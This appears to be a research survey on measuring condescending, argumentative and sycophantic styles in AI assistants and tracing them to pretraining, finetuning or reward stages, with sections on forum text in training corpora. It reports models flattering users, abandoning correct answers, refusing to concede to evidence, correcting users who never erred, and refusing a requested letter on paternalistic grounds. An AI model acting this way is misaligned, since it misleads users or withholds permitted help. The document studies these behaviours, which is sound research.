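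*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) has a separate label for replies that are oversimplified and patronising, with the example "Let me explain this in the simplest possible way." But the judge has to choose exactly one label, so a reply that is both soothing and patronising, like those that users attributed to GPT-5.2 Instant, would count as only one of the two. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow published specifications of their behaviour, quotes a more specific rule. It requires the assistant to avoid condescending or judgmental language and to help "without over-explaining or diagnosing", two behaviours that an annotator can look for.

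*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma et al., 2026) measured condescension as the difference between two replies to the same question. The study put each of 500 questions to five models, once plainly and 26 times after a mention of a disability, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility." In one example, a user asks a model to derive the Black–Scholes equation, which gives the price of a financial option, and it does. If the user first asks about the settings of a screen reader, the model leaves out the mathematics, compares options to insurance and offers to go into more detail.

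Their formula for the change in tone is a weighted sum:

tone shift = 0.20 × "you" + 0.35 × analogies + 0.30 × simplifying phrases + 0.15 × phrases that underestimate the user + 0.20 × unrequested offers to adjust the answer

Each term reflects how much more of the feature appears after a disability is mentioned. The average shift was small, 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upadhyay and colleagues combined the shift in tone with a measure of lost technical content, and the combined index correlated at 0.76 with how disrespectful people found the replies. This supports the index as a whole, but doesn't show that the tone formula would work by itself.

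Random variation alone would also make the average positive, because every term except the last counts a decrease as zero. The study generated only one reply to each plain question, so a repeat should generate two and measure how much they differ. Some of the effect is probably real, though, because the reading level, which could go up or down, fell by an average of 0.86 of a school grade.

For confrontation, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) labels individual phrases instead of whole replies. Its categories are explicit refutation ("is false"), indirect pushback ("is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"), praise and confirmation. The annotation team practised first and discussed disagreements until the definitions were clear, and its two English speakers then reached a κ of 0.82. This is much higher than the agreement for either corpus of condescension, probably because annotators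 can recognise a refutation from its wording.

The same study shows why an investigator shouldn't treat softness as good in itself. Seven models received false statements from supposed students and professors who wanted help finding something to read. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, often indirectly. In an experiment with 300 people, only explicit refutation reliably made English and German speakers less inclined to believe the false statements. Chinese speakers changed their minds significantly only when the reply first affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly. At least in English, a measure that penalises directness could favour replies that leave the user misinformed.

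Users also complain that Claude won't back down. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their answers for good reasons. When a model had answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it had answered wrongly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model would ignore the unsupported suggestion and accept the evidence.

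The four small models in the study accepted the evidence in 54% to 64% of cases on average. When the same evidence began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim, this fell to 40% to 56%. This resembles the complaint, although "I think" may also have made the evidence sound less certain. Training a model to resist pressure could make it more stubborn in general. On one set of fact-checking questions, such training reduced a Llama model's unjustified changes of mind by 33 percentage points, but also reduced its acceptance of evidence by 54 points.

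*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) also found overcorrection. Models that had learned from anti-sycophancy examples accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' correct suggestions. But these users offered no evidence and said they were unsure, so rejecting their suggestions was less stubborn than ignoring a source would be.

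### A coding scheme for replies

None of these measures covers the habits on Cohen's list, but they can inform the design of one that does. The new measure should code particular acts within a reply, with each act defined in relation to what the user wrote and exclusions stated explicitly. Four codes would cover most of the complaints.

| Code | Mark it when | Example | Do not mark |
|---|---|---|---|
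| Correction of something the user did not say | The reply disputes a claim that is absent from the user's messages | The user writes that antibiotics sometimes cause diarrhoea. The reply objects that not everybody who takes them gets it. | A correction of something the user clearly implied |
| Caveat that changes nothing | The user would do and believe the same things without it | The user asks how long to boil an egg. The reply says six minutes, "though tastes differ". | "Longer at high altitude", which would matter to some cooks |
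| Refusal to concede after evidence | The user has supplied good evidence, and the reply neither accepts it nor gives a specific reason to doubt it | The user pastes a museum's current opening hours, which show that it opens on Mondays. The reply says that "open" can mean different things. | An objection that the hours are for a different museum |
| Instruction the user did not need | The user has shown that they already know it, have done it or have no use for it | A user who has mentioned being a pharmacist asks about two drugs. The reply says to consult a pharmacist. | The same advice to a user whose expertise is unknown |

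The code for unneeded instructions covers a form of condescension, such as telling a calm user to "take a breath". The other codes mostly describe the argumentative register. Telling a user who is looking for love that they are not broken fits the first code, because it denies something the user never claimed. A single reply can receive several codes.

Two annotators could practise on about 50 replies, discuss their disagreements and tighten the rules. They could then separately label several hundred new replies without knowing which model wrote them. They should calculate κ for each code, since a good average could hide a code with low agreement. They will probably disagree most about the useless caveat, because they have to guess what would matter to the user. A "borderline" option, like the one in *Don't Patronize Me!*, would show how often they are unsure.

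A language model could then label the remaining replies if it agrees with the annotators nearly as well as they agree with each other. In *Pushback in a Haystack*, Gemini 3.5 Flash had a κ of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the English speakers.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Each question should come in two versions, one from a user who is right and one from a user who is wrong. For example, one user says water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and the other says it boils at a higher one. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used such balanced pairs in training, so that a model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. Pairs serve the same purpose in a test, because a model that contradicts everybody would do well with users who are wrong and badly with users who are right.

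Annotators should also score whether a reply corrects the user separately from how it does so, because otherwise a model could improve its score by no longer correcting anyone. An answer key, written in advance, identifies any user mistake worth correcting. Annotators first record whether the reply corrected it, then apply the four codes.

The user's tone has to stay the same across the models and versions being compared. A former trial lawyer describes an informal test of its influence in *Does your AI perform badly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The lawyer opened five chats with Claude Opus 4.6, posing as a man sentenced for assaulting his wife, with a different degree of remorse in each. The man then asked for a letter saying he would miss court for a dentist's appointment. Claude was warm towards the remorseful versions and refused to write the letter, which would have harmed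 the man's interests. It became more distant as the remorse disappeared, and wrote the letter for the unremorseful versions. Chance may explain some of this, since the lawyer ran only one chat per version.

Saved memories can have an even clearer effect. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a business argument ten times without memory and never asserted a flaw in it. With notes saved from earlier chats, it asserted a flaw all ten times. One reply without memory praised the argument for wisely rejecting a false dichotomy, but after a note about a student who wanted strict grading, the model called the same move a straw man. Testers should therefore switch memory off and use the same system prompt throughout. They should also fix the permitted length of replies, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that it affects whether a challenge makes a model abandon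 a right answer or correct a wrong one.

Another problem with comparisons based on ordinary conversations is that the proportion of users' claims that are wrong can change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge flags 5% of a model's replies to correct claims as confrontational and 40% of its replies to wrong ones. If a new version behaves the same way but people use it for harder questions and make more mistakes, the judge will flag a larger share of its replies overall.

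| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims from users | 900 | 600 |
| Flagged replies to correct claims (5%) | 45 | 30 |
| Wrong claims from users | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged replies to wrong claims (40%) | 40 | 160 |
| All flagged replies | 85 of 1,000 (8.5%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) |

The new version looks more than twice as confrontational, although its manner hasn't changed. Both versions score 22.5% if the test gives equal weight to correct and wrong claims. It is still better to report the two rates separately, because a model that confronts mistaken users more often may be behaving as it should. Cohen's complaint about Claude's behaviour when the user turns out to be right concerns the 5% rate for correct claims.

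## Finding the training stage at which the style appears

Suppose an assistant does badly on such a test and often corrects users who are right. An investigator should find out when in training the habit appeared before searching the pretraining text for people who do the same. A large enough collection of web pages contains examples of almost any annoying habit, so finding this one there won't show that the assistant learned it during pretraining.

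Knowing the stage at which the style appears narrows the search. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on about 3.9 billion documents (Hamilton and Mimno, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, 2026) but finetuned on only a few million example replies (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026). If the style first appears after finetuning, the search can start with those replies. If it first appears during reinforcement learning, there may be no document to find, because the cause could be whatever scores the model's replies.

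### Measuring every checkpoint

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training. Few developers publish checkpoints from between the training stages, but the Allen Institute has done so for Olmo and another model family, Tülu 3. Finetuning for both families includes an extra step, *preference training*, between training on example replies and reinforcement learning. In this step, the developer supplies pairs of replies to the same prompt, and training makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Both families use a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO.

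The investigator gives the same paired prompts to every checkpoint, has annotators code the replies blind, and plots how often each code appears at each training stage. If a model wrongly corrected users in 4% of its replies as a base model, 5% after training on example replies, and 20% after preference training, the investigator would examine the preference pairs first.

Knowing which model each checkpoint was trained from helps identify the stage at which the style appears. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct's training on example replies began from a Think checkpoint, not from the base model. A jump in how often the style appears between the base model and the resulting Instruct checkpoint could therefore come from either version's examples.

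Finetuning can make a style common even if the model learned it in pretraining and seldom used it before, so a low rate of the style in the base model doesn't rule out the pretraining text as its source.

### Getting a base model to reply

A base model needs a prompt that a reply would naturally continue. The simplest consists of the word "Question", the user's message and then the word "Answer". Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used prompts of this kind to measure sycophancy in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Their base models often generated further questions after the reply, so the researchers discarded outputs containing phrases that indicated this. For one benchmark, they also had another model remove incoherent replies, and they reported the base model's score with and without this filter. Reporting both scores is good practice because the replies that pass a filter may not be typical.

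Another option is to put a few example exchanges before the question. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) showed that a fixed prompt of this kind greatly narrows the gap between a base model and its finetuned version. It also found that finetuning changed the choice of token in only 5–8% of cases, mostly in stylistic words and safety disclaimers. However, a base model tends to continue in the tone of the examples, so courteous examples could hide a quarrelsome tone that the model would otherwise show.

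Another method is to have every model continue a human text, as in the register studies. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, did this with essays, news, fiction, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts, and kept only continuations within 20% of the human text's length. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the finetuned models' texts but only 9.2% of the base models'. However, only the finetuned models had received their prompts in a *chat template*, the hidden markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. When three finetuned models received the same plain text as their base models, their detection rates were still 31, 51 and 90 percentage points higher. The prompt format therefore explains part of the difference, but not most of it. A limitation of this method is that the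 model has no one to argue with.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) took the most controlled approach in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They asked multiple-choice questions and measured the probability that each of 13 checkpoints gave to each letter. They ran every checkpoint with and without a chat template, and found that the template neither created nor removed the sycophancy. But the base version of OLMo 2 stopped answering with a letter once the conversation reached a second turn, so they excluded it from that part.

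### How the framing decides the result

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether base models are sycophantic, and Yao and colleagues found that much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers framed the prompt. In one framing, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" comes before the question. Every base model moved towards the claimed answer, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. In the other framing, the model answers first and the user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Here the base models mostly kept their answers, while the finetuned models changed theirs more often.

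An investigator would trace sycophancy to pretraining using only the first framing, but to finetuning using only the second. The habits on Cohen's list could also be split between the two stages. A pointless caveat in a first reply may well have a different origin from a refusal to concede in a third, so the prompts need to cover both kinds of reply.

The study also shows how a rate can change for an unexpected reason. It measures how firmly a model holds an answer by its lead over the suggested alternative:

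gap = log(probability of the model's own answer) − log(probability of the suggested answer)

The *push* of a suggestion is the amount by which it reduces this gap, and the model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the alternative 30%, a gap of 0.7. After finetuning, the probabilities are 98% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. The same push of 2 would change the base model's answer but not the finetuned model's.

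Finetuning made models more certain, increasing their typical lead by a factor of two to twenty. A finetuned model might therefore concede less often only because it is more certain, not because it has learned to argue. Comparing replies to questions on which the checkpoints were equally certain beforehand would separate these explanations.

### What stage-by-stage measurements have found

Nobody seems to have tracked an argumentative style across the stages of training. The nearest measurements are of sycophancy, which is roughly its opposite. Yang and colleagues tested Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and a smaller model, SmolLM3, on three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

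| Behaviour | Base model | After example replies | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

The three rows show quite different patterns. The tendency to protect the user's self-image develops mostly during training on example replies, while siding with the user's opinion increases most during reinforcement learning. In all three families and on all three benchmarks, the score after training on example replies was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training, which most researchers had blamed, plays a secondary role.

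The base model's 78.4% in Yang and colleagues' study does not necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that their base models mostly stood by their answers, because the two studies put different pressure on the models. Yang and colleagues judged free-form answers and used rebuttals that escalated from a simple objection to tailored arguments and citations.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On its measure, sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training and stayed high afterwards. Preference pairs that set a large model's reply against a very small model's produced more agreement than pairs that a GPT model had judged. Even if everyone accepted that the behavior came from preference training, that answer would be incomplete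 because it leaves out the kind of pair used.

The training stage responsible for a style in one model may not be responsible for it in another. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the meaning of a model's replies varies when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. Olmo 3 Think lost 62% of the base model's variety by the end of training on example replies and only another 4% in preference training. Olmo 3 Instruct lost 38% and then another 23%. Both versions went through the same kinds of training with different data. The stage can also differ with model size. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), training on example replies narrowed the range of likely continuations most for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, while preference training narrowed it most for the 13-billion-parameter one.

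*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether quarrelling comes straight from the pretraining text. The study had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue stories from *The New Yorker*, and used a classifier to label the emotion in each sentence. About 47% of the base model's sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20% of the human writers' and 7.5% of the fully finetuned model's. So finetuning suppressed conflict in this model, which is the reverse of what users think happened to Claude. Some of the drop may come from the change of prompt format between the base model and the other checkpoints. The study also measured conflict within stories, not quarrels with the reader.

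*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) comes closest to a stage-by-stage test of contradiction. Parikh gave 106 models 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as answers. The measure is the percentage of "yes" replies to "Luna is the better choice, right?" minus the percentage to "Is Luna the better choice?" It is positive for a model that goes along with the user and negative for one that resists. Parikh tested both names, so a model's preference for one of them cancels out.

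Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, scored +7. Opus 4.6 scored −42, Fable 5 −32 and Opus 5 −15. These scores don't match the complaints very well, since Cohen found Opus 4.6 polite and Fable insufferable. They also depend on how the neutral question is worded. The average over all models was −7 with the wording above, −17 when the question was "Should I go with Luna?" and about −1 when it named both options. Most models that resisted "right?" agreed with a user who had "settled on Luna", so they seem to be reacting to the specific wording.

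Parikh then ran the test on checkpoints from four open training pipelines, including those of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and found no detectable resistance at any stage. He suggests that recent commercial models may have had a training step that the open recipes lack. If so, an investigator who uses Olmo as a stand-in for Claude could carry out the procedure correctly and find nothing, because Olmo doesn't have the habit.

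### "Delve" and the lighthouse keeper

Researchers have made more progress with individual words. By 2024, many people had noticed "delve" appearing far more often in scientific abstracts and suspected that ChatGPT was the cause. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that had become much more common since 2020 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human scientists did. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words.

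They listed six possible causes: the pretraining text, the example dialogues in finetuning, the model's architecture, the choice of algorithms, an association with scientific writing, and the preferences of the people who rate replies. They could test only some of these, and only indirectly. The words were far rarer in arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia and a large collection of news than in abstracts written by ChatGPT, which counts against the pretraining text as the cause. The words were also not especially common in any regional variety of English, although commentators had suggested that "delve" came from raters in Nigeria.

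For the later stages, Juzek and Ward compared how predictable texts were to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, with lower scores meaning more predictable. The base version scored 1.62 on human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's, while the chat version scored 1.05 and 0.89. Something in finetuning evidently made prose like ChatGPT's more predictable to the model, but the comparison can't separate the effect of example replies from that of human ratings, or the effect of "delve" from that of everything else in the abstracts.

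They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the words. The result was inconclusive, but participants disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with ChatGPT.

The follow-up, Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), had a better design. They first found the words that the finetuned Llama 3.2 used more than its base version when continuing scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" topped the list, rising from 0.6 to 51.4 per million. They then had the finetuned model write many abstracts on the same topics, and paired abstracts containing many of these words with abstracts containing few. They recruited 400 raters from the Global South, where AI companies often hire such workers. Raters chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 ratings that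 passed the quality checks.

This shows that raters could supply the bias, since training can amplify a slight preference, but not that they did. The two versions of Llama also differ in their training on example replies. Juzek and Ward set that difference aside because nobody had linked such training to word overuse. Checkpoints from between the stages would settle which stage introduced the overuse. The preference also reversed when the wordier abstract contained "nuanced". Raters chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time, even though no word had increased more in use.

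Olmo 3's training data is open, so researchers can check how often a stylistic habit appears at each stage. Hamilton and Mimno asked four models, including Olmo 3, to write 20,000 stories. Just over half had a lighthouse in them, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including "lighthouse", "clockmaker" and the name "Elias". "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories but only 4 times per million in the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data. The 11 words were also rare in its finetuning data, where at least one appeared in 3.0% of stories in the example replies, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

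These figures point to the later stages, but they describe the training data, not what each checkpoint wrote. Asking every checkpoint for a story would be an easy next step. The study also suggests that searching by frequency can mislead, because stories with one of the 11 words made up under 4% of the stories in finetuning but seem to have shaped nearly all of the model's own.

### OpenAI's goblins

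The most complete trace so far is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. They found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very alarmed.

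With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became more common. ChatGPT let users choose a personality at the time, and a second analysis found the mentions concentrated in one called Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI used this comparison to rule out a general internet trend, which should have spread the word "goblin" more evenly. But a model that had learned the word from internet text might also use it mainly with users who had asked for whimsy, so the clustering alone doesn't show that later training caused the habit.

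Stronger evidence came from the rewards. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words. A difference in subject matter can't explain this, because the outputs were for the same task.

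Goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, so the habit had spread beyond the prompt. Model outputs had also entered later training data. The example replies for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Each new model could therefore learn the habit from its predecessor's writing as well as from the reward.

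OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before these changes. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex that forbids mentioning the creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction.

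OpenAI doesn't report goblin counts for its base models or any retraining in which only the reward changed, so it hasn't measured how much each cause contributed to the rise. But its main conclusion is convincing, and an outsider couldn't have reached it, because only the company can see the rewards and training outputs that provided the decisive evidence.

### From words to a manner of arguing

A program can count single words like "delve" and "goblin" in millions of replies without knowing anything about the user, but it can't count unwarranted corrections that way. Even with animal words, OpenAI had to consider the context, and found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

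OpenAI's audit could still be a model for an audit of arguing. Someone with access to the training outputs would take prompts in which the user is right, sort the replies to each prompt into those that object and those that don't, and check which group the reward scores higher. Sorting would be the hard part because it would need a classifier instead of a word search. If that classifier is a language model with the same bias toward objections as the reward, it will tend not to flag the replies that users complain about.

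## Technical mailing lists and forums as candidate sources

If the tests pointed to pretraining, an investigator would next need candidate genres to compare with the assistant. The Hacker News commenter named the Linux kernel mailing list and Stack Overflow, and Cohen named Reddit. For each, we would like to know how people write to one another there and how much of that writing ends up in a model's training data. A detailed study of the kernel list answers much of the first question, but the answers to the second are rougher.

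### The Linux kernel mailing list

Developers who want to change the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, email a patch to its mailing list. Maintainers, who are responsible for parts of the kernel, reply with a review and accept the patch, reject it or ask for changes. In *The "Shut the f**k up" Phenomenon*, Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021) measured how often these discussions become uncivil, meaning unnecessarily disrespectful.

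They collected 406,719 review emails from January 2018 to March 2019, which formed 55,396 threads. They studied only rejected patches, because rejection suggests conflict. The list doesn't record decisions consistently, so they treated a patch as rejected if they couldn't match it to a change in the kernel's code. After removing threads with no patch or no real discussion, they drew 372 at random and discarded 110 in which the maintainers had accepted the patch. The remaining 262 threads contained 1,545 emails.

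The first author read each email in the context of its thread and marked every sentence that conveyed a mood. This produced 16 features, of which seven were uncivil: bitter frustration, impatience, irony, mocking, name calling, threats and vulgarity. An email counted as uncivil if it had at least one uncivil sentence, and as technical if it had none of the 16 features. The second author then recoded the 191 emails in which the first had found at least one feature, and their agreement (κ) averaged 0.62. Nobody rechecked the emails that the first author had coded as technical, so this figure doesn't measure how much incivility the first author missed.

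| Type of email | Number | Share of all emails | Share of emails with any of the 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1,377 | 89.1% | – |
| Uncivil | 112 | 7.2% | 66.7% |
| Civil | 56 | 3.6% | 33.3% |

The two-thirds figure in the paper's abstract is easy to misread as describing the whole list. The 7.2% figure is more relevant for estimating what a model would learn from these threads.

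Even 7.2% probably overstates the hostility of the list as a whole. About half of the threads concerned rejected patches, which Ferreira and colleagues chose because they expected conflict there. They also chose a period with several controversies, when Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, took a break from maintaining it and the community adopted a code of conduct. They coded no discussions of accepted patches, so the study gives no rate for the full list.

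The coding is also quite broad. It classifies "Did you actually test this?" as uncivil, and a complaint that somebody's email program had corrupted a patch as bitter frustration. But it classifies a reviewer's calm explanation of why a patch is wrong as technical. The study therefore doesn't measure how often people on the list contradict each other, which must be much more than 7.2% of the time when they are discussing a rejected patch.

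Before the main study, Ferreira and colleagues showed three emails from the list to people at a Linux conference. Two sentiment-analysis programs had rated the first email negative, but half of the participants called it civil and only 30% called it uncivil. Its recipient, who was in the room, explained that the sender was a colleague of 20 years and not a native speaker of English. The archived email doesn't include this history, so a model trained on it could learn the bluntness without the relationship that made it acceptable.

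### What sets off the hostility, and what follows it

Frustration, name calling, impatience and mocking were the most common uncivil features. Maintainers wrote 86 of the 112 uncivil emails. They were reacting to solutions they thought inappropriate (72 sentences), breaches of the community's conventions, such as sending a patch to the wrong list (56), and poor code (40). Developers mostly reacted to the maintainers' feedback (13 sentences), the conventions (12) or a breakdown in communication, such as a maintainer misunderstanding them (12).

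So most of the hostility came from reviewers who thought they had found a real flaw. Cohen has a different complaint, that Claude objects to things the user never said. A model could perhaps learn to object from these reviews and then object when there is no flaw, but the study has no evidence about that further step.

The replies also show little sign of a flame war. Developers retaliated in only ten of the 86 cases in which a maintainer had been uncivil. They dropped the discussion in 24, accepted the criticism in 19, discussed the matter civilly in 18 and gave a civil technical explanation in nine. Maintainers were less patient, escalating in five of the 26 cases in which a developer had been uncivil.

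Ferreira and colleagues found incivility more often in email threads that contained an argument, which they define as two parties disagreeing and each giving reasons. In those threads, 60 of 361 emails were uncivil (16.6%), compared with 52 of 1,184 in the other threads (4.4%). These counts seem to conflict with their conclusion that there was no evidence of a relationship between incivility and arguments. The counts better support the conclusion that people can argue civilly, since 83% of the emails in threads with an argument were not uncivil, and that people can be rude without arguing.

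These figures can't stand in for Stack Overflow or Reddit, where the participants and the rules are different. TalkDown doesn't provide a rate for Reddit, because Wang and Potts looked for comments that someone had called condescending. Comparable figures would require a random sample of threads from each site, coded by the same criteria.

### How forum text gets into a training corpus

Some early open collections, such as the Pile (2020), combined separate sources that their creators had selected by hand. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) lists Wikipedia and Reddit as typical sources. As developers came to need trillions of tokens, they turned to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and genres became harder to identify.

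*OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for the pretraining text of OLMo 2, and none is a dedicated collection of forum or mailing-list text. Dolma 3 Mix, the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3, has no such collection either. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), 76.1% of these tokens come from Common Crawl, 13.6% from scientific PDFs and 6.9% from code on GitHub. Mathematical web pages, arXiv papers and encyclopaedias make up the rest. Any forum threads in the mix are therefore mostly in the Common Crawl text.

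A page from the crawl has to pass several filters before it reaches the model. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute began with 252.6 billion documents and removed spam, non-English text, and pages with too many symbols or too much repetition, which left 38.8 billion. An email that is mostly code might well fail these filters.

Deduplication then cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents by removing exact copies, and to 9.8 billion by removing near-copies. A third step removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, keeping at least one copy of each. This could affect mailing lists in particular, because people often quote the message they are answering. If this step removes the quotation but keeps the reply, the model trains on a rebuttal without the claim it rebuts. An investigator could check how often this happens by comparing list archives before and after deduplication.

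Finally, a classifier scored the surviving pages by how closely they resembled examples of good text, and the developers included up to seven copies of the highest-scoring pages. The examples included chatbot conversations and questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5). Because of these examples, the filter may favour pages in which people explain things to each other, but it doesn't test for politeness.

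### How much forum text there is

Wettig and colleagues sorted the pages of a cleaned, 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 formats. One format combines comment sections with discussion forums, and another covers question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange, which includes Stack Overflow. They then measured how two popular quality filters changed the proportions of these formats. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations, which also includes ELI5. FineWeb-Edu selects text for its educational value.

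| Text | Comment sections and forums | Question-and-answer forums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before quality filtering | 8.3% | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| After the DCLM filter | 12.4% | 2.6% | 15.0% |
| After the FineWeb-Edu filter | 4.4% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

Two developers who start from the same crawl could therefore have shares of forum text that differ by a factor of 2.7. A new filter could also change how much arguing is in a model's training data, even if nobody decides to add or remove a forum.

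The Allen Institute classified Dolma 3's web pages by topic but not by format, so it didn't measure the share that came from forums. If forums make up between 5.6% and 15.0% of its web text, as in the table's other datasets, they account for roughly 4% to 11% of the whole mix, or 250 to 680 billion tokens. The upper end seems more likely because Dolma 3's quality classifier resembles DCLM's. But the Allen Institute also increased the proportion of pages about science and software, which could have raised or lowered the forum share.

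These statistics have no separate category for mailing lists. If we assume that a kernel review email averages 500 tokens, the 406,719 emails that Ferreira and colleagues collected would come to about 200 million tokens, and 25 years of emails at the same pace would come to about 4 billion, or 0.07% of Dolma 3 Mix. With such a small share, the kernel list alone is unlikely to have set an assistant's general tone, but it remains possible, since the words in the lighthouse stories were also rare in Olmo 3's training data.

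A text's source site can also be a poor guide to its register. After its main pretraining, Olmo 3 went through a shorter stage called midtraining, in which 5.9% of the tokens came from a dataset named Reddit-to-Flashcards. The developers made it by selecting academic forums on Reddit and having GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions, so the text reads like an exam even though its facts may still come from Reddit.

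The leading laboratories don't publish such shares for their own models. An outsider studying Claude or ChatGPT therefore has to use an open collection as a *proxy corpus*, a substitute for the undisclosed training data. This substitute could be quite misleading if the two were filtered differently.

### How classifiers label web pages

These shares depend on classifiers because nobody can sort billions of pages by hand. In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (2024) trained one on hand-labelled pages from a collection of 72,504 documents in 16 languages. They call their categories registers, although many, such as recipes and news reports, are genres.

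There are nine main categories:

- narrative
- informational description
- opinion
- informational persuasion, such as advertising
- interactive discussion
- how-to or instructions
- spoken
- lyrical
- machine-translated

Sixteen subcategories add detail, and a page can receive several labels.

The best version reached an average F1 of 79%. This rose to over 90% when Henriksson and colleagues removed documents with uncertain labels, which suggests that much of the error comes from pages that don't clearly fit any category. People find such pages difficult to label too. In samples labelled by two experts, agreement ranged from 78% for French to 84% for Swedish. At least three of four crowdworkers agreed on only 69% of the English pages.

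The hardest part was telling *hybrids*, pages that combine several categories, from pages with only one. Hybrids make up as much as a quarter of the web. One Swedish page starts with a story about eating breakfast before going out to pick berries and ends with a recipe for scrambled eggs. Other pages mix the categories throughout, for instance by putting opinionated advice among neutral instructions.

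A similar problem arises in measuring forum text. In most of their experiments, Henriksson and colleagues gave the classifier only the first 512 tokens of a page, while the median English page had about 800. If a short news article is followed by 200 angry comments, those 512 tokens might contain little besides the article, and the classifier might label the whole page as news.

Researchers used this classifier to label a large web collection described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025). In the English part, 6.5% was labeled only as interactive discussion. Another 23.6% had multiple labels, and some of those pages presumably contain discussion too. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) report in *Register Always Matters* that a less thoroughly cleaned version of the collection has about 314 billion tokens of interactive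 discussion. They used some of it in an experiment where they trained models on single registers.

Wettig and colleagues instead built their classifier by having a large model, Llama 3.1 405B, label web pages and then training a much smaller model to imitate it. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small one assigned the same format 91.8% of the time overall, and 80.5% of the time for the format on which they agreed least. These figures measure agreement with the large model rather than with people, and they exclude the 21% of pages where the large model's confidence fell below that threshold.

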